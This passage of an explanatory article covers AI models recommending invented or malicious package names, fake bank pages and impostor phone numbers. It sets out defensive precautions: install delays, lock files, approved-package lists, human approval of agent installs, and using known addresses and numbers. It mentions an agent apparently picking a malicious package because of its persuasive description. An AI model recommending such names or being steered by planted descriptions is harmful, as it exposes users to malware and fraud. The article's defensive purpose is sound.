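Models go on recommending a package name after the malware is removed, so what happens to the name matters too. When npm replaces malware with a harmless placeholder, anyone who follows the recommendation gets the placeholder. PyPI deletes the package, so the name is safe only if the administrators also stop others from taking it. Reporting a problem to npm can be difficult. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that its support site redirected them to a programme that pays for security flaws, which was unsuited to a researcher's list of names.

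### Precautions for programmers

A programmer can avoid much of the danger by waiting before installing new releases. PyPI recommends setting Python's installers to ignore recent releases, for example those less than three days old. This gives researchers time to find malware and PyPI time to remove it. A three-day delay would have stopped the infected versions of litellm and of telnyx, another hijacked package, because PyPI blocked both within four hours of the upload. An attacker could not easily get around the rule by registering a name early, because the installer checks the age of each release.

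The main drawback of the waiting period is that it also delays security fixes, so PyPI suggests combining it with a tool that looks for known security flaws. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default.

Waiting to install a new package doesn't help if nobody finds the malware in time. One PhantomRaven package still had downloads every week more than three months after Koi Security's report, and a three-day wait would have made little difference to those later users.

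Programmers can also use a lock file, which records the exact version of each package and a checksum, a short code that changes if the contents do. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of litellm installations fetched the newest version, which a lock file would have prevented. But a lock file protects only packages that a project already uses. It cannot show whether a new name from a chatbot is safe, and if someone adds a malicious package, the lock file will record it like any other.

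A list of approved packages gives the strongest protection against invented names. If an employer lets staff and agents install only packages that someone has reviewed, any attempt to install a newly invented name fails, whether or not an attacker owns it. Such a list would have blocked PhantomRaven and the npm campaign of August 2026, as long as no reviewer had approved the packages. PackMonitor can use an approved list in place of all of PyPI, which would remove its main weakness. Reviewing packages takes time, and programmers have to wait whenever they need a new one. A bank can probably justify that more easily than a student with a hobby project.

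Requiring a person's approval before an agent installs anything is easier to set up, but how well it works depends on what the person checks. PyPI advises users to verify every project name and not to copy one from an AI model or a stranger online. Finding the name on the registry isn't enough. A reviewer should compare it, letter by letter, with the name in the installation instructions on the official site of the project they want. That would expose a package such as unused-imports, because the real project's instructions give a longer name.

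Approval protects less well against packages with persuasive descriptions, such as PromptMink's. A reviewer who read only the description could well have agreed with Claude's choice. Frequent approval requests also interrupt the agent's work, and a person who has approved 50 harmless packages may not look closely at the next one.

### Precautions for everyone else

The safest way to reach a bank's login page is to type the address from a bank card or statement, or to use a saved bookmark or the bank's own app. Any of these would have avoided the fake Wells Fargo pages that Perplexity and Copilot recommended, as well as any phantom domain. They also protect people from false links in text messages and emails.

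Phone numbers need similar care. A customer can take a bank's number from the back of their card and an airline's or cruise line's from the booking confirmation. Alex Rivlin, who reached an impostor, would probably have reached Royal Caribbean this way.

Printed numbers don't always work, though, as Marcia Hannon found with her Swiss tickets. When they fail, it is better to open the company's website from its known address and look for a number there, even if that takes longer. Some companies, such as Swiggy, have no customer helpline, so any number presented as one is false.

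Paying by credit card can limit the damage if these precautions fail, as it did for Rivlin and Hannon. It does not protect passwords or identity documents the customer has handed over.
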